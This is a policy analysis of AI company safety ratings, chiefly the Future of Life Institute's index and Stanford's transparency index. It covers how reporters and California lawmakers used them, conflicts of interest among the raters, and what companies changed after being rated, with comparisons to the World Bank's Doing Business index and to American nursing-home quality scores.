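A draft of the World Bank's 2018 Doing Business index had China falling from 78th to 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was an important contributor. According to the law firm WilmerHale, Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to its president pressed the team to improve China's position. The team changed some of the inputs, which raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, enough to keep it at 78th. Georgieva denied any wrongdoing. The Bank ended the index in September 2021, and its successor,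 Business Ready, scores countries by topic without ranking them overall.

By then, many other decisions depended on the Bank's figures. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, the indexes that used them included the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index and the Heritage Foundation's and Fraser Institute's indexes of economic freedom. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used the data on starting a business to help decide which countries qualified for grants. An altered figure could therefore affect several rankings and an aid decision at once.

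The Bank was especially exposed to pressure because the countries it ranked were also its shareholders. AI companies don't own FLI, and they currently have little reason to pressure its reviewers, since the main effect of getting a C instead of a C+ is some embarrassment. They would have a much stronger reason if a government refused contracts to companies graded below a C.

Openness would help, but it may not be enough. The Bank published its methods and much of its data, but it was people inside the organisation, not outsiders, who discovered the changes to China's score. Outsiders would be even less likely to notice a change to one of the FLI reviewers' grades, which are confidential.

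### When the rating is about somebody else

Countries that climbed the Doing Business ranking were improving their own position, but AI safety ratings grade companies, so a legislature has no rank of its own to protect or raise. India's reforms are therefore better evidence of how a company like Meta might respond to a D+ than of how Congress might.

Like the investors in the survey experiment, legislators are professionals reading a ranking of somebody else, and some of them will probably use it to compare companies. But an investor can put her money in the country she prefers, while a legislator usually has to write one rule for every company.

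A government might still see a domestic company's grade as a judgement on the country. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, came last in FLI's index, and French politicians might respond by pressing it to improve. But they could just as easily attack the index, as Mistral has done.

The experiments on individual politicians apply better to AI ratings because they don't depend on the politician being ranked. The Danish councillors were comparing two outside suppliers, much as a legislator might compare two AI companies. The American legislators were deciding whether to trust information someone else had brought them. Politics and who presents the information should therefore affect how legislators treat AI ratings too, though the effects could be much larger or smaller.

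The problems with depending on a single number apply here too, and they matter most to a legislator who wants to write a rating into law. A law that required a C+ from FLI would make a company's legal position depend on seven volunteers' confidential grades and on a cut-off that OpenAI missed by 0.02. The legislator could instead take one of FLI's indicators, such as testing by an outside group before release, and require it directly. A regulator could check compliance, and the law would still work if FLI stopped publishing its index.

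## How AI safety ratings appear in the press and in lawmaking

Most people who see an AI safety grade will see it in a news report. Lawmakers' use of the grades is harder to trace. The staff analysis of SB 53, California's main AI safety law, cites no rating, although several raters campaigned for the bill. Stanford's transparency index did reach the experts whose advice the bill followed, and the index's lead author helped write that advice.

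### What led the stories

Coverage of the Winter 2025 edition of FLI's index was mostly about how badly companies did. Tech Brew first ran Patrick Kulp's article as *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025). Fortune republished it as *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) and added in the headline that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index". Existential Safety is only one of the index's six domains, and all three companies had a D overall, so people who read only the headline would have thought the companies had done worse than they had.

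Other outlets opened their stories similarly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) began with FLI's verdict that the companies were "far short of emerging global standards". The Independent began with the companies' failure to manage catastrophic risks. In a photo caption, it also said that researchers had rated products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but FLI had graded the companies that make them.

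Two of the reports on the Summer 2026 edition led with companies' retreat from safety commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. The public radio programme Here & Now took the same angle in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The news agency AFP led with the ranking instead, in a report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

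The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put the weakened pledges sixth in its list of nine key findings, well below the ranking. It may have given them more prominence in its press release. Either way, they made a useful lead for non-experts, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one, while nobody outside FLI can check a grade such as a C+ that way.

If a single number narrows debate, reporters can be expected to focus on overall grades and on small changes that cross a cut-off. Fortune, AFP and Axios all reported overall grades, and none listed a company's six domain grades. But AFP and Axios did not mention one such change, OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C.

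Both reported changes in rank instead, which can mislead in the same way. Meta rose from sixth to fourth by overtaking xAI and Z.ai, and all three had a D in the previous edition. When companies are that close, a small change in score can move one of them two places.

### What readers learn about the method and the rater

| Report | Edition | Led with | Method | Limits and criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
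| Fortune (Kulp) | Winter 2025 | Low grades, especially for existential safety | Panel, public sources and survey, in one sentence | None |
| AFP, on NDTV | Summer 2026 | The ranking | Panel, sources and the six categories | Mistral's objection |
| Axios | Summer 2026 | Weakened pledges | Panel, 37 indicators, sources and who answered the survey | FLI's advocacy, the panel's shared concerns, Mistral's objection |
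| Here & Now, web summary | Summer 2026 | Weakened pledges | "Third-party review" | None |

Fortune, AFP and Axios all explained that a panel had graded the companies on public information and survey answers. None mentioned that FLI has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A reader could easily have concluded that the reviewers had inspected the companies.

The articles also differ in how they describe FLI. Kulp called it a "watchdog" and AFP a "think tank". Neither term indicates that FLI campaigns on the issue it grades, though Kulp mentioned near the end that it had recruited signatories for a statement against superintelligence. Axios gave readers what they needed to judge the source, which the other two mostly did not. It reported that FLI had long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share FLI's worries. It also included Mistral's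 argument that its customers can build their own safety controls into open models.

Kulp quoted only Max Tegmark, FLI's president, mostly on regulation. Tegmark wanted "an FDA for AI", referring to the American agency that approves medicines, and complained that the law is stricter on sandwich shops than on AI companies. The grades can't establish whether he is right, but they gave a reporter a reason to call him. A rating can influence debate this way even if readers forget the grades.

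### A ranking error

In its final table, FLI put Z.ai fifth, Alibaba Cloud sixth and DeepSeek eighth. The AFP report on NDTV swapped Z.ai and DeepSeek, although an earlier paragraph had correctly put DeepSeek just behind xAI, which came seventh. NDTV said it had changed only the headline, so the mistake probably came from AFP's text.

FLI gave Z.ai a D- and DeepSeek an F, so the two companies are not close. A business that relied on this article to choose between them would have picked DeepSeek, which FLI graded lower. The article also placed all three Chinese companies in the bottom half of the ranking, although one of them ranked fifth out of nine, which is exactly the middle.

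FLI also makes small errors. It writes that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, but the highest grade in its table is a D+. A journalist who copied that sentence would make the top companies look better than FLI rated them. None of these errors changes the general picture, but a reader who relies on a grade as a cue is unlikely to check the original table.

### A bill analysis without ratings

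In California, committee staff write an analysis of a bill before legislators hear it. The analysis summarises the evidence and arguments and lists the bill's supporters and opponents, so it is a sensible place to look for ratings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September 2025. By then, FLI and Stanford's team had each published two editions of their indexes.

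John Bennett's 29-page analysis cites no ratings. Its 43 footnotes refer to sources such as the International AI Safety Report, news articles and the companies' own documents. Yet Bennett describes a problem that ratings are meant to solve when he writes that companies' model cards vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others.

People who rate AI companies still tried to influence the law, but they did so as advocates, and the analysis does not mention their grades. FLI and AI Lab Watch, another scorecard of AI companies, registered their support for the bill. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the FLI reviewer Stuart Russell directs, also supported it. Encode, the group run by the reviewer Sneha Revanur, was one of the bill's three sponsors, the outside groups that formally champion a bill.

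The missing citation doesn't prove that ratings had no influence. Bennett cites Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 directly, but his footnote would look the same if a rating had led him to it. Supporters could also have shown grades to legislators in private meetings. Keyword searches can mislead too, since a search of the analysis for "scorecard" finds a supporting organisation with that name.

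A citation wouldn't be strong evidence that a rating influenced a bill either, because a legislator who already wanted the bill could quote a failing grade to defend it. The experiments on Danish councillors would lead us to expect this. SB 53 is also only one bill in one state, so we can't use its analysis to judge how often politicians elsewhere bring up ratings in hearings, letters or debates.

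### The route through California's expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three academic leaders to recommend a better approach. Their working group published its advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al.). According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

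The working group called the 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index "a key resource" and used its scores to identify topics on which AI companies tell the public too little. If the index shaped SB 53 through the group's report, we might expect the bill to cover the topics with the lowest scores.

| Topic | Average score that the working group cited | SB 53 as it stood in September 2025 |
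|---|---|---|
| Where training data comes from | 32% | No requirement |
| Risks of the model | 47% | Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments |
| Measures to reduce those risks | 31% | Large developers must describe them in a published framework |
| Impact after release | 15% | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Protecting model weights from theft | None | Large developers must describe their practices in the framework |

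The bill is a poor match for the scores the working group cited. Legislators included the protection of model weights, for which the group had cited no score, and left out training data, which scored only 32%. They had a good reason to leave out training data, since California had passed a separate law on it the year before. On impact after release, the lowest-scoring topic, the bill covers only serious incidents, while the index also covers ordinary matters such as how many people use a model.

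Several people worked on both the index and the California report, which is another reason to be cautious about crediting the index's scores for the report's advice. Rishi Bommasani, the index's first author, was one of the report's two lead writers. Percy Liang, his co-author on the index, was a senior adviser to the report, as was Daniel Ho, who sat on the advisory board of the 2024 index. Arvind Narayanan, from the same board, gave feedback on a draft. They knew how little AI companies disclose from years of studying it, and could have given California much the same advice without scoring the companies.

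The idea of transparency reports may also have passed from a public rating into law. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) turned the index's 100 indicators into a model for reports that companies could publish and governments could require. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" with each new frontier model. The shared name suggests a link, but the Biden administration and the G7 had also asked companies for public reports of this kind, so the legislators could have taken the idea from several places.

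Bennett's analysis of the bill for the committee quotes the working group's paragraph on safety practices but stops one sentence before the index's scores of 47% and 31%. The same committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July hearing, ends the quotation at the same point. A legislator who read either analysis would have seen the working group's argument but not learned that a rating had supported it.

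The index informed the report, which in turn informed the bill, but nothing suggests that SB 53 would have been different without the index. The strongest argument for the index's influence is that it gave the working group figures for a claim the group would otherwise have had to make without them.

Journalists wanted to know which companies came first and last in the index, whereas the working group quoted averages across 14 developers. Averages suit people designing one rule for a whole industry. Raters could reach legislators more easily by publishing such averages, which FLI leaves out of its scorecard.

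However, the working group quoted only averages below the index's overall average of 58 that year. This is reasonable because the group was looking for gaps, but a reader who saw only those figures would think companies were more secretive than they appear in the full index.

### From laws back to ratings

Laws have had a more visible effect on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index than it has had on them. For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI matched its indicators to provisions of the state measures SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, as it had already done for the EU's Code of Practice. Reviewers saw the relevant provisions next to the evidence, as a baseline for what many of the companies must do or have agreed to do. FLI says the comparison was only for context and did not set the standard for any grade.

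Reviewers may still grade differently when they know what the law requires. One might give less credit for a safety framework that a company had to publish anyway, while another might treat compliance as a sign of good practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among American states on requiring developers to publish and implement such frameworks. Once every large American developer has one, raters will be able to tell companies' frameworks apart only by their contents.

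New disclosure laws could make the ratings more reliable. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. FLI relies on companies' own accounts, so it benefits if they risk a fine for lying. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but raters won't see these because the state keeps them confidential.

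FLI also holds companies to standards that legislators have rejected. In July 2025 the committee wanted SB 53 to require yearly independent audits from 2030, but by September legislators had removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. FLI's 2026 index still criticises companies' frameworks for lacking "genuinely independent audits". This criticism is fair if audits make companies safer, but it means a company can fully obey the law and still lose marks over a requirement that FLI's side failed to get included.

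### The rater as a party to the debate

Two of the 37 indicators in the index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) concern a company's politics, although its two-page summary calls the index "impartial" (FLI, 2026). One is how the company engages with AI safety laws, and the other is whether it has endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. FLI helped to organise that statement and, according to Kulp, enlisted signatories ranging from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide. A company can therefore lose marks for refusing to support FLI's own campaign.

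Revanur's position raises a similar problem. Her organisation, Encode, sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the bill's registered supporters. A reviewer might think well of a company that backed her organisation's bill, and Anthropic came first in the index. FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. That may be true of financial ties to the companies, but a bill's sponsor has a different kind of interest when she grades how companies respond to regulation. FLI doesn't say whether Revanur graded the domain that contains this indicator.

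There are good reasons for safety ratings to consider a company's lobbying. Otherwise, companies could earn marks for reassuring statements. A company's promises are harder to believe if its chief executive warns about catastrophic risk while its lobbyists fight every safety law. The Future of Life Institute found this sort of gap at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

A company can oppose a safety bill for safety reasons. Three business groups objected that SB 53 puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, even though a small company could build an equally dangerous model. The groups may have wanted a weaker law, but they could cite Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, who had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. A reviewer who counted all opposition to SB 53 against a company would penalise this argument along with the bad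 ones.

The two political indicators are among the ten in the Information Sharing domain. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, raising a company from an F to an A+ on both would add 0.86 to its domain score and about 0.14 to its overall score. By comparison, Anthropic's overall score is 0.38 higher than OpenAI's.

Removing the whole domain is a tougher test, since reviewers may have given those two indicators far more weight. The other five domain scores then average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google DeepMind. The ranking stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are nearly tied, might swap places. The political indicators therefore can't explain who came first or last.

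A shared outlook among reviewers could affect the grades more than those indicators do, because it could influence every domain. If all seven reviewers think companies are dangerously unprepared for superintelligence, they will probably all grade strictly. A less worried panel might rank the companies in much the same order but could give Anthropic a B+ on the same evidence. The finding that no company scored above a C+ is therefore more open to bias than the ranking. Most headlines about the Winter 2025 edition were about the low grades.

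FLI's defenders can point out that it publishes its evidence, has a mixed panel and averages the reviewers' grades. The published evidence is the most convincing of these safeguards. FLI prints the grading sheets its reviewers used and the companies' full survey answers, so a company can identify a factual mistake or an omission. But outsiders can't check how a reviewer got from that evidence to a D+.

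The panel's members work in Britain, Canada, China and the United States and include specialists in machine learning and in international governance, but their opinions are less varied. Axios named Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj as reviewers with significant concerns about advanced AI, and Krueger initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In its press release for the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) quoted Maharaj, who discussed psychosis among long-term users of AI and complained that "we are being told not to worry". She may be right, but readers will find it harder to see her as a neutral examiner when she appears in the rater's publicity.

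Averaging limits the effect of one unusual reviewer. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one marks a company a full grade too low, the company's overall score falls by only 0.024. Even that can matter near a cut-off, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Averaging does not correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

Other raters also have ties, though of a different kind. Bommasani and colleagues disclosed in their 2024 index that Liang had co-founded an AI company, Together AI, and had earlier worked at Google and consulted for Microsoft. Critics might suspect such a rater of being too kind to industry and FLI of being too harsh. People who know enough to grade an AI company have usually worked with the industry or formed strong views about it, so a panel without such ties or views would be hard to find.

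FLI could answer much of the criticism with little effort. It could say which reviewers graded which domains, ask anyone whose organisation sponsored a bill not to grade companies' positions on it, and publish a second overall score without the two political indicators. Recruiting as reviewers a few respected researchers who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk would take more effort but help more. If they also gave the industry poor grades, FLI's opponents would find those grades much harder to dismiss.

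## What AI companies changed after being rated

Raters expect companies to improve once the public can compare them. Two ratings have run long enough to test this. Stanford's transparency index has had three editions since October 2023, and FLI's AI Safety Index has had four since December 2024. Companies disclosed much more by Stanford's second edition, then much less by its third. Most companies rated in both of FLI's last two editions scored lower in the latest one.

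### Stanford's index from 2023 to 2025

The average score on Stanford's index was 37 out of 100 for ten companies in October 2023, 58 for fourteen in May 2024, and 40.7 for thirteen in December 2025. Because the mix of companies changed each time, the six that appear in all three editions are a better guide to how scores changed. The scores below for those six come from the figures and changes that Wan and colleagues report.

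| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

(The 2025 paper also gives Anthropic a 43 and Meta a 28 in places. The table uses the scores that fit the changes it reports.)

The six companies gained 7 points on average over the whole period, but almost all of that came from AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. The other five averaged 38 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 again in 2025.

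Bommasani and colleagues used the same 100 indicators in the first two editions but gathered evidence differently. In 2023, they searched for public information themselves. In 2024, they asked each company to report on every indicator, and companies could use these reports to disclose information for the first time. They found that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise therefore came from information that companies published during the rating process.

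These disclosures are the best evidence that rating AI companies has changed what they do, and some were substantial. Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclosed that training its model used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model it was scored on.

Other gains were less impressive. The average score for data labour, which covers the people who write and label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no such workers outside their own organisations. Without those three, the new average was 36%. OpenAI gained one point, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

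Bommasani and colleagues also borrowed a test from Raji and Buolamwini's audit of face recognition systems. In that audit, three companies that researchers had publicly criticised a year earlier had greatly reduced the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, while two companies new to the audit still had large gaps. If Stanford's first edition had a similar effect, the eight developers it had already rated should have outscored the six newcomers in 2024, and they did, but by only one point.

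That result suggests that writing the report mattered more than having received a bad score the year before. It doesn't rule out an effect from the earlier score, because the newcomers had volunteered and could read the indicators in advance. Three of the six newcomers were also judged on open models, which tend to score higher, compared with three of the other eight companies.

### The fall in 2025

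Stanford's researchers rewrote most of the index for 2025, adding 55 indicators, adapting 36 and leaving only nine unchanged. They also made some indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

Fewer companies also cooperated in 2025, when 7 of the 23 that the researchers contacted wrote reports, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. The researchers compiled reports for another six, including Anthropic and Mistral, and these scored about half as high on average as the reports that companies wrote themselves.

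Either change could have lowered scores without any company becoming more secretive. However, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years, so a change of author can't explain why Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Wan and colleagues also compared what companies disclosed on the same topics in both years and found clear cases of companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

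The researchers became more cautious in their conclusions. In 2024 they thought the index had probably contributed to the improvement. In 2025 they wrote that the progress had reversed, and that on many topics they did not expect market forces to improve transparency. They still see lasting effects at AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM, whose score rose from 64 to 95. Almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of the examples the researchers supplied, so the index shaped how IBM reports.

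It is less clear that the index made IBM want to report. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. Some developers told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. In those cases, the index may have worked by giving customers a list of things to ask for, which was one of the ways its creators hoped it would work. Companies have much less reason to respond if their customers don't ask about transparency.

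### What companies and raters say about the effect

Companies have been more forthcoming about why they don't disclose information. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google worried that rivals could combine its figures on computing power with other details to work out its methods. Of the companies that declined to take part in 2025, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer and another said its team was too busy. In 2024, some large companies told the researchers that lawyers, engineers and executives all had to approve a disclosure, which suggests that a lack of staff time limits transparency, as secrecy does.

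The strongest claim that FLI's index has influenced companies comes from FLI's own chair, Max Tegmark, who told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He noted that more than half the companies had answered the latest survey, after showing little or no interest at first, and said this showed that they care.

Tegmark may have heard about such discussions from people inside the companies, but he also has an obvious interest in the index looking influential. Participation is weak evidence because companies get credit for answering. Over roughly the same period, participation in Stanford's index fell by half. Effort may partly explain the difference, since FLI asks 35 questions and Stanford asks for a report on 100 indicators.

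Interviewing the people involved would provide better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights Index, which rated technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the rater's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. The same approach could show whether anyone at Meta or OpenAI had ever used an FLI grade to win an argument.

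### FLI's last two editions

The last two of FLI's four editions are reasonably comparable because FLI made few changes to its indicators or panel between them. The ranges below are for companies whose earlier score is known only as a letter grade. They assume that FLI gives each company the highest grade whose cutoff its score reaches.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
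| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Between −0.04 and +0.36 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | −0.07 |
| Meta | D | D+ | Between +0.02 and +0.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Between −0.12 and −0.42 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Between −0.13 and +0.17 |
| xAI | D | F | Between −0.35 and −0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | Between −0.53 and −0.83 |

At least five of the eight companies scored lower, and only Meta certainly scored higher. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that being rated leads companies to improve steadily, but they don't prove that companies became less careful. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, may have lowered some scores. Reviewers may also expect more of companies as models become more capable, even though FLI asks reviewers to apply absolute standards.

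Changes at particular companies are more informative than the averages, because they can be compared with what else was happening at the time.

### Meta's safety framework

FLI credits Meta with a framework that gives more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. Meta's D in December 2025 may have had some effect, given the timing. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks, and FLI links these updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Penalties under the EU's AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Wan and colleagues, and the Act applies to Meta even though the company had not signed the Code of Practice.

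The Chinese companies are a rough comparison for Meta. FLI also graded Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in December 2025, and none of them had published a framework by the next edition. They faced the same rating but different laws, and FLI notes that China has no binding national rules that explicitly address frontier AI risks. This makes the law a more likely cause than the grade, although Chinese companies may also care less about an American nonprofit's opinion.

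Meta's omissions also fit the legal explanation. Reviewers complained that its framework doesn't disclose its thresholds or give the board power over releases. FLI still recommends that Meta set up a way to audit the framework, but SB 53 doesn't require such audits. If Meta had added them, the case for FLI's influence would be much stronger.

Meta's leadership had also changed, and reviewers noticed a shift in the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI afterward. The new leaders might have written a better framework regardless of what FLI said, or they might have been the first to take the grade seriously.

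### Whistleblowing policies

FLI has probably had its clearest effect on whistleblowing, where details that companies gave in its survey are public because FLI asked for them. The survey devotes 16 of its 35 questions to the subject, and FLI publishes the answers. FLI reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, while Meta and Google DeepMind have either shared details through the survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

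The two published whistleblowing policies are harder to credit to FLI. Stanford's index also gives a point for disclosing one, and Wan and colleagues say they added that indicator partly because regulations had begun to protect whistleblowers. So a company might publish a policy just after an FLI edition mainly to prepare for a new law.

The policies are also better at letting people report a concern than at dealing with it afterwards. Reviewers praised companies for offering several ways to report, some of them anonymous, but even the best companies scored at or near zero on some later stages, such as standards for investigating a complaint. A hotline is quick to set up and easy for a rater to recognise, while fair investigations take trained staff. This suggests that companies do the easiest scored work first. It isn't a case of scored work crowding out unscored work, because FLI scores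 both.

FLI's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

### xAI's missing survey

xAI answered FLI's survey for the December 2025 edition but not the next one, which FLI sent out on 20 April 2026. Its grade then fell from a D to an F. The missing survey can explain only a little of this directly. If a reviewer weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, going from an A+ to an F on survey participation would lower a company's overall score by 0.07, and xAI fell by at least 0.35.

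xAI's silence on the survey may have hurt it in a less direct way, since reviewers had less evidence on matters such as whistleblowing and external testing. But they also had serious complaints unrelated to the survey. FLI reports that they criticised xAI over "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

The rating could also have caused xAI's silence. A company that expects to fail gains little from answering 35 questions, and its answers might give reviewers more to criticise. But xAI also didn't write a report for Stanford in 2025, when it was still answering FLI, so its reluctance to help raters isn't specific to FLI. Axios reports only that xAI did not respond.

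Companies with the most to hide are likely to skip a voluntary survey. If FLI lowers their grades for not answering, the grades reflect cooperation with FLI as well as safety, but without a penalty, other companies have a reason to stop answering too.

### The weakened pause pledges

Four companies have retreated from their pledges to pause development. FLI says that since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has promised only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do, rather than to pause on its own. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. FLI says that Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has also backed away from its commitments.

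The main reason companies give is competition. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. But according to FLI, they would do so only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a strong commercial reason not to stop alone.

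Grades put little pressure on companies to keep their safety commitments, because losing a full letter in Safety Frameworks lowers the overall score by about 0.17. When Anthropic weakened its pledge, FLI's reviewers harshly criticized the change, and one said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's framework still earned the highest grade of the nine companies, and the company kept its C+ and first place overall, so a reader who saw only the overall grades would not have known about the change.

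California's SB 53 may also have contributed. Companies risk a fine under the law if they violate their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise less in them. Anthropic rewrote its policy a few months after California passed the law, but the timing is only weak evidence of a link, and competition is enough to explain the change.

All four companies weakened this promise. If public grades could hold companies to any promise, it should have been this one, because it was written down, easy to check and already under FLI's scrutiny. Ratings might still have delayed the change, since each company knew that FLI would report it.

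### Scored and unscored safety work

These cases all concern practices that raters can see. If ratings also draw effort away from other safety work, the damage would be in areas that raters don't examine. FLI concedes that by focusing on practices it can observe and document, it may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, so it looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. But a company could study carefully whether its model helps hackers and still protect the weights poorly.

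FLI also describes benchmark results as a minimum, incomplete measure of current harms. It lists several harms that are hard to measure, including effects on education and users' loss of independent thinking. The table below gives a rough overview based on both indexes' indicators and the limits FLI describes.

| Kind of work | What raters score | What stays mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Published evaluations and outside tests before release | How carefully companies check models that only their staff use |
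| Security | Whether a company describes how it protects model weights | Spending, and whether the protection would stop a skilled thief |
| Speaking up | Whistleblowing policies and known cases of retaliation | Whether staff raise doubts in ordinary meetings |
| Research | Published safety research and support for outside researchers | Unpublished research and routine fixes |
| Harm to users | Benchmark results and publicly reported incidents | Slow or diffuse harms, such as dependence on chatbots |
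| Resources | Organisation charts and how teams share computing power | Safety budgets and the number of safety staff |

Raters can sometimes get companies to disclose more about a neglected topic by asking about it. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier review by Wang and colleagues of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including on security. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. Stanford then added an indicator on preventing theft to its index, and 8 of the 13 companies it rated earned the point in 2025. Wan and colleagues say the index led some of them to make new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't show exactly how much disclosure changed.

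### Looking for effort that moved

To find crowding out, researchers would need to know how much effort a company put into unscored work before and after a rating rewarded something else. The most useful figures would be the number of staff and the computing power assigned to each kind of safety work each year. Stanford asks for similar information, with one indicator on how companies organise their staff and another on how they divide computing power between teams. Wan and colleagues report that only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed an organisation chart. Their scores also imply that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not disclose how they divide their computing power.

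Other public data would be much harder to interpret. A safety researcher who resigns may be protesting neglect of safety or taking a better job, and the public usually learns which only if she explains. A rise in incidents could mean that a company has moved people away from security, but also that more people use its models, that the models can do more damage, or that journalists are paying closer attention. FLI began scoring serious incidents only in 2026, so it has no earlier grades for comparison. AI Lab Watch might have helped track companies over time, but according to FLI, Zach Stein-Perlman had last updated it in September 2025.

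Researchers could learn more when a rater adds a new indicator. They could choose two similar practices, one that the rater is about to start scoring and one that it will continue to leave unscored, and ask companies in confidence how many people work on each. If staff moved from the unscored practice to the scored one after the announcement, that would be good evidence of crowding out. If the number of staff grew for both, that would suggest a spillover. Companies might be more willing to answer a government institute or an academic team that promised not to publish their names.

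For now, companies leave a lot of scored work undone. None of the nine companies in FLI's index ran controlled trials of whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing harm, although FLI has an indicator for such trials. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its carbon emissions while Stanford was still giving a point for doing so. In the multitask model, a rating leads companies to neglect unscored work only if they value the reward enough to do more of the scored work. Companies that pass up these points are probably not neglecting much other work to raise their scores.

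## What happened to unscored quality in other rated industries

Outsiders cannot see whether an AI company has moved staff from unscored safety work to scored work. Researchers studying American nursing homes, hospitals and schools have had better data, because inspectors, insurers and education departments kept measuring things the public ratings left out. They found that unscored quality fell in some places as effort shifted to what was scored, and improved along with scored quality in others.

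### Nursing homes after 2002

In April 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began publishing comparable quality scores for nursing homes in six states, and that November it extended the scheme to the whole country. The scores covered selected aspects of residents' health, such as how many needed help with daily activities. State inspectors continued to check each home on about 190 points, from nursing care to administration, and issued a citation wherever it fell below the minimum standard.

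Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the aspects of quality that were scored and got worse on those that were not. Lu found no evidence that the homes cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have moved effort rather than reduced it. They also had a commercial reason to improve their scores, since demand for places became sensitive to changes in them.

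Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, gives effect sizes. It covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, when only the six pilot states had scores. Lu measured the change between homes visited before and after April in the pilot states, then subtracted the change over the same months in other states. Citations had followed similar trends in both groups until April.

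| What Lu measured | Scored? | Change linked to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with bladder or bowel problems | Yes | Down about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6% |
| Residents confined to bed | Yes | Down |
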